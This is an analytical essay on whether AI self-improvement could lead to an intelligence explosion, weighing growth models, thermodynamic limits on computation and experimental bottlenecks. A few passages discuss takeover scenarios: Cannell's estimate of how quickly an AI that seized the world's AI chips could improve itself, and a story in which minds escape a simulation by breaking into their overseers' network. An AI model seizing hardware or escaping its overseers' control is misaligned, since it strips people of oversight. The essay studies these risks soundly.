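Human population did grow hyperbolically, but that growth ended far short of a singularity, so the record gives some support to both sides. A well-known 1960 model that assumed continued hyperbolic growth predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), uses the model as a warning, since demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Hyperbolic growth ended because families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link between better technology and more minds. That particular limit wouldn't apply to AI systems that do research, since a company can add more of them by buying chips.

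In his second post for CITP, Felten based his own model on chess. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, chess programs' hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially, but their Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, rose almost linearly. Felten suggested that designing better machines may be similar. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows roughly as T log T over a long time T. Between year 100 and year 1,000, for example, it would rise about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold under linear growth. The AI would keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion.

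The model is mathematically sound, but chess supports it only weakly. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time, or at odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. At 1,000 points the odds are more than 300 to 1. Linear progress in Elo is therefore exponential progress in the odds of winning, and there is no special reason to treat either scale as the measure of intelligence. Felten also mentions in passing that chess algorithms became exponentially more efficient. In the economists' model this efficiency is A, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

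Thorstad argues more broadly that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs far better evidence than it has. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that sustained, accelerating growth will leave machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that the remaining problems would be just as hard for an AI, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

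Thorstad's most important example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to maintain this pace rose eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this figure to challenge a model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the model by assuming that hardware and software had improved at a steady exponential rate with roughly constant effort, in which case AI systems that joined the work would raise p to 2. This support fails because the effort wasn't constant.

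But the eighteenfold rise is much less damaging than it sounds. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while an eighteenfold increase in effort is only a little more than four. If cumulative effort rose by about the same factor, r for chips was around 5. Even on Thorstad's figures, p then falls only from 2 to about 1.8, still well above the threshold. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply while returns are still high enough for an explosion. This doesn't mean that chip progress will explode, since better chips need new factories as well as new ideas, and many experts expect Moore's law to end. Its history is also weak evidence about AI software.

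Thorstad's other argument from hardware is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computation brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. This is a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with hardware. It matters less to the labour model, in which 33 million times the computing power runs 33 million times as many researchers of unchanged ability. A sceptic then has to argue that the extra researchers would add very little.

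### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky wanted to settle this dispute in his 2013 paper. It concerns what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much better at thinking an AI becomes when it spends its thinking on improving itself. He asked each side to write down its curve for these returns and to say which historical facts would refute it.

Yudkowsky's own evidence comes from human evolution. If better minds required exponentially more design effort, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take ten times as long. He admits that this is a drastic simplification. Natural selection is also very different from laboratory research, and we can't tell from a record that ends with humans how much harder further improvement would be. Still, the evidence counts against the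 idea that returns on design effort were already falling sharply before minds reached human level.

He also argues that an AI would respond to obstacles, unlike the simple physical processes that growth equations usually describe. An AI that found one route to improvement getting harder would look for an easier one, whereas the uranium in a nuclear pile does nothing to counteract a control rod. An equation with a fixed exponent p leaves out such behaviour. The same objection applies to any curve fitted to the past, including those that predict an explosion.

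Thorstad makes a related objection to Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from ordinary people, who didn't. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that high returns will last. Ord reaches a general version of this conclusion mathematically. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the returns at every level of A, so a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude one without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. An estimate of r still provides limited evidence, for an explosion if it is above 1 and against one if it is below 1.

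### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Every equation so far treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a laboratory designs a model, trains it, and then uses it to help design the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are mathematically possible.

Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level, which is the step-by-step counterpart of p = 2. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after fifteen months, 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is still finite on every date, because only a limited number of rounds fit in before then and each one adds a finite amount.

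A true singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. If the rounds shrink too slowly, their total length grows without limit. For example, if they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, only about 12,000 fit into ten years. The size of each improvement hardly matters by comparison, because adding 1 in each of infinitely many rounds is enough to reach infinity, while a finite number of finite improvements always gives a finite total.

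Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Better training methods take months, and new chip technology can take decades. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system and the gains soon run out. He notes that Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training but didn't suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

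If generation time has a floor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. It begins as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, provided that each generation still improves A by a constant proportion. Finally, growth levels off at some ceiling.

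Verdon was probably right, then, that no finite-time singularity is coming, though the light cone isn't the best reason. Ord's scenario includes a long period of exponential growth, as Verdon predicted, but this doesn't imply that the growth would be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one doubling every two years takes twenty. A quantity doubling every month would also grow exponentially, and would take ten months. In the 2023 interview Verdon also spoke of a "diagonal" asymptote, which strictly means linear growth. A floor on generation time isn't enough to produce linear growth, because each round would also have to add the same fixed amount however capable the AI had become, whereas Ord finds constant proportional gains quite plausible.

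Safety advocates lose the claim that growth becomes infinite at a finite date, along with any forecast that depends on that date. According to the summary of Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that defenders of the singularity retreat to weaker versions when challenged. Giving up infinite growth is a small retreat, however, because his own definition of the hypothesis also covers sustained exponential growth.

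The remaining dispute is over how short the rounds can become and how many will occur before the ceiling. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, because rising growth rates alone wouldn't show where the process was heading. He also thinks AI research could be dangerous without growing faster than exponentially. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would go through a decade of ordinary progress every year.

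## Thermodynamic limits on computation and how far away they are

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) used thermodynamics, the physics of heat, energy and disorder, to argue in 2022 that intelligence is bound to grow, but in 2026 Verdon used it to argue that intelligence can't grow overnight. His argument depends on how far computers are from the physical limit. Physics gives a fairly good answer for hardware, but nobody has more than a rough guess for software.

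### A universe that favours growth

The founders begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. In his theory, matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to fall into arrangements that absorb the energy well and give it off as heat. They build on it roughly as follows:

1. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
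2. Things that copy themselves capture more energy, so the universe favours life and evolution.
3. Intelligence helps living things find energy, and companies and markets do the same on a larger scale, so the universe favours these too.
4. People should therefore help civilisation to grow larger and smarter, in line with the "will of the universe".

For the first step the founders cite work on fluctuation theorems by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks's result, from 1999, compares the chance of a process with the chance of its exact reverse:

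P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process releases into its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, its motion turns into heat in the cloth. The laws of mechanics also allow the reverse, where the atoms of the cloth all push together and set the ball rolling, but the formula shows that this is extremely improbable.

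England extended this result to compare two possible futures of the same system. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on LessWrong, goes through his equation term by term. Which future is likelier depends on how close each one is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could undo itself, how much energy the system dissipates on the way, and how much that amount varies between routes. More dissipation makes a future likelier if everything else is equal, and the founders' argument uses only this part of the equation.

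The critic finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much about any particular system. A plot of soil with a tree on it and a bare plot turn nearly the same amount of sunlight into heat, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. The difference is chemistry, which enters through the other terms, and nobody can calculate those for a planet.

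A more basic problem with claims about what the universe favours is that England's theory assumes something outside the system is doing work on it. The Sun does this for the Earth, but as far as anyone knows nothing does it for the universe as a whole, so the theory doesn't apply there. Civilisation would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the aim. Supermassive black holes hold more than twenty orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars, and dropping matter into a large one produces far more entropy than feeding the same matter to living things.

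Even a sound version of the argument would not establish how fast intelligence would grow. A tendency towards greater intelligence is equally compatible with a doubling every century and a doubling every day. Thermodynamics determines which changes can happen, but their speed depends on the routes available. At room temperature, for example, graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly to observe.

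If the tendency were as strong as the founders believe, it would be a reason to expect an intelligence explosion. They hope to hasten what they call the "technocapital singularity". In his 2026 interview on Manifold, Verdon still tied the "arrow of progress" to the arrow of time and called progress inevitable.

### Verdon's argument and its missing premise

In the same interview, Verdon said that "doomers" had expected human-level AI to improve itself overnight because they didn't necessarily understand optimisation theory and "the thermodynamic limits" to computation. He didn't say which result in optimisation theory he had in mind. The thermodynamic part can be written out like this:

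1. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy cost for computation.
2. An AI has to compute in order to improve itself, so the energy it has limits how much it can improve.
3. Human-level AI will already be running close to the thermodynamic limit.
4. So human-level AI can't improve itself enormously overnight.

Verdon left out the third premise, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow. A lower limit on the energy needed for computation doesn't prevent efficiency gains in computers that use a million times that much.

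His own plans contradict the premise that thermodynamics will stop AI near human level. His company, Extropic, is designing a new kind of chip, and he told Manifold that it is hard to beat the impact of "10,000 times more intelligence per watt". He also compared very clever people, whose brains run on 20 watts, with Anthropic's model Mythos, which he guessed might need a megawatt. That is 50,000 times as much power, though a cluster of that size may serve many users at once.

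Verdon could reasonably reply that new chips take years to design and build, so the gain won't be immediate. But that argument is about engineering and manufacturing, not thermodynamic limits.

### The Landauer bound

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum cost of erasing information in 1961. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, the heat is at least

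E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27 degrees Celsius, this comes to

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit

One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) convert this into a limit for AI chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for Forethought. An operation that turns two eight-bit numbers into one loses eight bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, so they used roughly three million times the minimum energy.

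Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations. At 10^13 operations per joule, the arithmetic uses about 2.8 gigawatt-hours, a year's electricity for a few hundred homes. At the Landauer bound, it would use about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an electric oven for perhaps half an hour.

Engineers may never get close to the bound. The note cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current type of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips of this type would reach their limit in about fifteen years, and reaching the bound itself would take more than forty.

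The bound also applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid the bound, but few people expect to see one soon. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies how much energy computation requires, reports that physicists in his field regard the idea as a non-starter.

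### Thirty-three orders of magnitude

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far effective compute could rise through better chips, better software and greater chip production, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | AI could learn as efficiently as a human brain, and then more efficiently |
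| Chip technology | about 2 with present types of chip, about 6 in all | Epoch AI's 200-fold estimate, then the Landauer bound |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, and solar power could raise the energy people capture 3,000-fold |
| Chip production with solar power in space | about 9 more | Capturing all the Sun's output would supply a billion times more energy again |

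Software alone would give 13 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together would give 19, and all three sources would give 24 on Earth or 33 with the Sun's entire output. The note describes itself as rough and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods.

The physics behind the energy figures is fairly solid, but the limits they describe are far off. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity at the time of the note, so a hundredfold rise would take them to between 10 and 30 per cent. If people now use about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, 3,000 times as much would be about a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet. The ceiling on energy use is therefore high, but nobody could build the solar panels needed to reach it in a year.

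The software figure is the weakest. It starts from the premise that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. The note assumes that GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time, would need 10^29, guessing that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. If an operation is worth the same in both, AI software would have to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to learn as efficiently as a brain.

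AI could also learn more efficiently than the human brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing, and evolution may not have produced the best ways of learning. Davidson estimated the room for improvement beyond the brain at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, in work still unpublished when the note appeared. That brings the total to between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

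Both parts of this sum are open to challenge. If a model that matches people needs only 10^26 operations, the gap below the brain shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The estimate of the room above the brain is a judgement with a range of eight orders of magnitude. Adding the low end of that range to the smaller gap still leaves six orders of magnitude. For comparison, GPT-4's training used roughly four orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-2's.

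Software is also the part that thermodynamics limits least. A better algorithm gets more out of each operation without changing how much energy the operation uses. Verdon's argument therefore doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which the chips would draw the same power as before, still millions of times above the Landauer bound.

### Cannell's argument from the brain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and worked on machine learning and graphics programming, has made a much more careful argument from physical limits in response to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. His reason, which Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, was that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out along each stretch of nerve fibre before they can fire again.

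In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the speed of takeoff depends on how close the brain is to the practical limit. If the brain is six orders of magnitude below it, computers that match the brain could still improve by six orders of magnitude. That would take about two decades of ordinary hardware progress, but an intelligence explosion could make it happen much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, machines that match it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff will be slower.

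Cannell thinks the brain is close to the limit, for three main reasons:

- **Reliable bits cost more than the minimum.** The Landauer bound at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts, a unit suited to single particles. A switch that works with so little energy goes wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it goes wrong about once in a hundred times, and dependable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the bound.
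- **Wires use energy too.** Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, and in ordinary wires a signal loses energy along the whole length. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre. At about ten bits a second, Cannell calculates that signals along it need between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- **Synapses do more than switch.** He treats each connection between neurons as a device that multiplies two quantities, using the size of an electrical signal to represent a number. To do this with eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, because a smaller number would leave too much noise. All the brain's synapses together then need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

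The brain spends about 10 watts on computation, so Cannell concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the best a conventional machine of its size could do. By similar reasoning, he estimates that 2021 graphics chips were within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limit.

If hardware can't improve much, an AI can grow suddenly only by taking over more of it or writing better software. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (April 2023), Cannell considered how far an AI could get by taking over more hardware. He estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 operations a day. He also estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and assumed that each further level takes ten times as many as the last.

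At the upper estimate, the first level above human would take 10^27 operations, which would take ten days for an AI that controlled all those chips. At the lower estimate, Cannell thought such an AI might climb about three levels in a week. He considered it unlikely that an AI could seize so many chips and train efficiently across all of them. The stock of chips has grown a great deal since 2023, and he noted that such growth would shift the estimate. On his assumptions, ten times as many chips would allow about one more level in the same time.

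Cannell concludes that an intelligence explosion within hours or days is possible but unlikely. He expects mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress, with a singularity in about 2048, rather than AI stopping near human level. He also thinks AI might eventually drive humanity to extinction by slowly outcompeting people in the economy.

### Is the brain really near the limit?

DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes each of Cannell's three reasons. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy, but the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to use noisy electrical signals, and a digital device could multiply two eight-bit numbers using about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving information has no minimum energy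 requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

DaemonicSigil mainly objects that Cannell presents practical difficulties as laws of nature. Almost nobody expects an inventor to overturn thermodynamics, so an argument based on it seems close to proof. An argument that superconducting wires are impractical deserves less weight, because somebody may make them practical.

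Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which don't recover the energy in their bits and are the only kind anyone knows how to build at scale. He accepted that he should say so every time. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, posted the same month, gives a more defensible version of his claim, that the brain makes good use of its energy compared with other practical 10-watt computers.

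Physicists whom Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, interviewed in 2020 give some support to both sides. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert argues in his interview that the brain uses so much energy that evolution has presumably made it very efficient. These views are compatible if the brain is much less efficient than physics allows but close to the best that cells, or today's electronics, can do.

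An AI taking off within weeks would have to use hardware that already exists, so the practical limit is the relevant one. DaemonicSigil's objections therefore do little to weaken Cannell's case against a sudden explosion in hardware. They matter more for what AI could become over decades, as designers find ways around the practical difficulties.

### Inefficient machines can use more energy

A different reply accepts everything Cannell says about the brain. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* commented that a superintelligence could simply build "a brain the size of a factory". Another compared birds with jet aircraft, arguing that a bird may use less energy per mile, but a jet is faster and carries passengers.

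The numbers support this reply. A machine that used 10,000 times as much energy as a 10-watt brain would draw 100 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost ten dollars an hour, which is less than many professionals earn, although the chips would cost much more than the electricity. All human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, less than one per cent of the energy people consume. A data centre doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain, which must run on the food an animal can find.

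Cannell's own figures lead to a similar conclusion. He calculates that a brain-like machine running a thousand times faster than a brain would need about 10 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data centre could power ten thousand of them, each doing a year of thinking in about nine hours. Nobody has built such a machine, and present chips waste a great deal of energy moving data in and out of memory. But the example shows that even if the brain is as efficient as Cannell believes, physics would still allow large numbers of machines that think far faster than people.

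According to another commenter, Cannell agreed that energy wouldn't tightly constrain early human-level AI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost. Whether power companies can supply that energy quickly enough is a separate question.

Cannell assumes that AI will reach human level when hardware becomes about as efficient as the brain. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* thought instead that algorithms as capable as the brain's would come first. These might at first run on very wasteful hardware, and we could then infer little from the brain's efficiency about how much room for improvement was left.

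That moves the disagreement to software, where Cannell admits most of the uncertainty lies. He argues that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution repeatedly arrived at much the same way of building intelligence in separate lineages, and that AI researchers have since found it too, in the form of large neural networks. He infers that a design many orders of magnitude better probably doesn't exist, or is extremely hard to find. He also points to video games, where programmers got nearly everything out of each new console within a few years, but even the best of them couldn't make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari.

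Cannell starts from almost the same estimate as Davidson and colleagues, that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime. Cannell treats the brain as a sign of roughly where the limit is, while Davidson and colleagues treat it as a level that AI will pass. The evidence for both views is thin. Evolution searched for a long time, but only among designs that could grow from an embryo, run on food and pass through a birth canal. Cannell himself calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

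### Bits per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, February 2026) extends the Landauer bound from computing to learning. The paper proposes two measures of how efficiently an AI uses energy: the bits of structure it learns about its surroundings per joule, and the bits of control it has over them per joule. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control.

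For learning, they derive an upper limit:

bits learned ≤ heat released / (kT ln 2)

At room temperature this is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, the same figure as for erasing, because a machine with finite memory has to overwrite something old each time it stores something new, and overwriting is erasure. For control they suggest a limit of about the same size, but more as a benchmark than as a proven result.

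The limit holds only if the machine reuses its memory, returns to its starting condition on average, and the energy spent on everything it brings in from outside is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi illustrate this with a machine that receives a supply of blank memory. It can copy information into the blank cells by fully reversible steps and in principle give off almost no heat, but this leaves out the energy spent elsewhere on blanking the memory. The limit also applies to quantum computers, because preparing and resetting their components takes energy.

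So physics limits how much an AI can learn per joule, but a model of today's size is nowhere near that limit. A model with a trillion parameters of eight bits each can store at most eight trillion bits. At the limit, a machine could learn that much with about 23 billionths of a joule. Actual training uses vastly more energy because each bit the model retains takes an enormous amount of arithmetic to produce.

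Takahashi and Hayashi also consider the diminishing returns from training larger models. In a common formula, a model's error above a fixed floor shrinks in proportion to C^−α, where C is the computing power used in training and α is a small positive number. The gain from one more unit of energy then shrinks in proportion to C^−(α+1). If α is 0.1 and a training run is ten times larger, its last joule reduces error by about a thirteenth as much. They attribute this to algorithms and to engineering losses, such as moving data and cooling chips, rather than to thermodynamics.

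The paper contains one link between efficiency and speed that could help an accelerationist. A reversible process gives off almost no heat only if it runs extremely slowly, so a machine that uses reversible computing to escape the Landauer bound has to give up speed. This trade-off would matter to a civilisation that had used up nearly all the other improvements, but it has little bearing on chips that use three million times the minimum energy.

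## Experiments and the cost of learning about the world

Even a computer running at the Landauer bound would have no information about a new drug's side effects until somebody had taken it. Verdon's argument from this lack of data may be the strongest that effective accelerationism offers, because it isn't clear that more thinking can replace missing observations.

### Verdon's argument from samples

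On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Verdon said that many people on the other side expect a sudden jump once AI reaches human level. In their story, the AI works out how to manipulate matter at the nanoscale, the scale of molecules, and assembles tiny robots. Verdon had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he told Fridman that "it's much harder than they think". Written out, his reasoning is:

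1. To control matter at the nanoscale, an AI has to predict how it will behave.
2. To predict well, it needs many samples of that behaviour, either from nature or from an accurate simulation.
3. Every sample has a minimum cost in computation and energy.
4. A more intelligent AI can't manage with far fewer samples or get them far more cheaply.
5. So an AI's control over matter will grow gradually, however fast it thinks.

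Verdon didn't state the fourth premise, but his conclusion depends on it. If a smarter AI could learn the same things from a thousandth of the samples, a minimum cost per sample would hardly limit it. His company, Extropic, is also trying to make samples cheaper. In the same interview, he described a "world modeling engine", built on its physics-based computers, in which a human-like AI could test its ideas.

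The conclusion limits what an AI can do with matter. It leaves open how intelligent the AI might become.

### Energy, computation and waiting time

Verdon says that learning about the world has minimum requirements "computationally, and thermodynamically". He leaves out the time experimenters spend waiting, which is usually the hardest of the three to reduce.

The minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for recording measurements is negligible. At the Landauer bound, a computer could record 10^15 bits of measurements, enough to fill 125 one-terabyte drives, with about three microjoules. A 400-watt laboratory freezer uses that much energy in less than ten nanoseconds.

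The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. To describe n interacting particles with two possible states each, a conventional computer may have to store 2^n numbers. That is about a million billion numbers for 50 particles, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Chemists therefore use approximations, but the accurate ones also require a lot of computation. With one of the most trusted methods, the computation grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much.

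Simulating how atoms move adds to the computation required. Atoms vibrate so quickly that a simulation usually has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Simulating a protein that takes a millisecond to fold therefore requires 500 billion steps, and each step depends on the one before. At 1,000 steps a second, the simulation would run for about sixteen years. Verdon is right that accurate simulation takes a lot of computation, although a better method could greatly reduce the amount.

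The process under study sets the waiting time in an experiment. Human cells in a dish, for example, typically divide about once a day. In January 2020, the drug company Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, so a designer a thousand times faster would have saved about two days. Manufacturing, testing and review took another eleven months, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

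### What an AI could infer from a falling apple

The best-known argument against the idea that learning needs many samples is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second. After six or seven weeks people have about four million bits, which form a kind of picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and others follow at the same interval. From the first two, physicists infer that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and they work out equations for the objects' motion. The third picture forces a major revision, but the fourth adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

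Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. A superintelligence watching through a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data, because each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But even under this limit, thirty perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick one theory out of a billion equally likely ones.

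The computational physicist titotal examines the apple example in detail in *could a superintelligence deduce*, arguing that a video contains plenty of bits but very few about gravity. Under Newton's theory, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^−12 newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. A webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the theory. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a weak force in the laboratory. Relativity is even harder to detect. In one classic test, astronomers looked for starlight bending by about a two-thousandth of a degree, which they could photograph only during a solar eclipse.

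In the post, the physicist also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics programs that contain no law of gravity.

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be on the AI's list of hypotheses, and titotal admits to attacking a stronger reading. But nobody can build anything with a theory that is just one of many on a list. Yudkowsky also concedes the main point in his account of the limit, where he says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. An AI can learn more from each observation than people do, but someone has to make the relevant observation first.

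The story's ending supports pure thought less than its moral does. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humans escape by getting into the aliens' computer network, reading their physics papers and persuading one of them to mix some vials, which produces the first nanomachines. So the humans depend on experiments the aliens had already done, and on an alien to do the mixing. The escape takes three days of alien time and half a billion years of human thought, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster.

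Researchers have recently tried something like the webcam experiment with real AI. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 张, 2026) describes several such attempts. One model, trained on data from before 1900, once produced the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. These were small projects by independent researchers, so their failures are weak evidence about what a much stronger AI could do.

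The same article describes a more informative experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong, even though it had far more systems to learn from than Newton did. The number of samples needed therefore depends heavily on the learner, and the large number Verdon has in mind may reflect the limits of present AI more than a limit set by nature.

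Einstein's discovery of general relativity suggests that discovery doesn't always take a lot of data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, points out that Einstein had too few measurements to find the theory by looking for patterns in them. Instead, he made an imaginative jump to new axioms and then worked out the consequences. Zahavy thinks current language models could plausibly work out the consequences but lack any mechanism for making the jump. If he is right, their limitation is not a lack of data, and an AI that could make such jumps might learn as much as Einstein did from as little data.

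The effects of drugs are harder to predict than those of gravity, because a few short equations describe gravity, while a human body contains tens of thousands of kinds of molecule that affect one another. An AI that made better use of existing data could choose more promising drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials now fail, so if AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. But each trial would take as long as before. A company testing a new drug to prevent strokes, for example, couldn't learn from existing data whether that drug damages the liver after four years of use.

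### Are scientists or experiments in short supply?

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested seven candidates: economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore answered each in turn in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They defined an intelligence explosion as a rise from human-level AI to AI that makes discoveries 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people do.

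On experiments, they concede that some work can't be split up, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month, but argue that we can't tell in advance which experiments have to be slow. Someone studying how chips are made may now have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a much smaller and faster test.

Goertzel and Loosemore mainly argue that if a shortage of scientists is what holds research back today, it would be an odd coincidence for experiments to have also reached their maximum speed. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. More scientists would presumably find faster methods, as scientists have in the past. Goertzel and Loosemore conclude that any limit on the speed of experiments is probably further off, though they admit to "significant uncertainty" about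 this.

The argument is good evidence that more intelligence would speed up research, but it doesn't support a factor of 1,000. Suppose that waiting for results takes up a tenth of a project's time and thinking the rest. The company would be right to complain about a shortage of scientists, but even infinitely fast scientists would make the project only ten times as fast. For a thousandfold gain, waiting would have to shrink to a thousandth of the project's present length. In medicine, by contrast, companies often complain about how long trials take, and they spend more on trials than on finding drugs to test.

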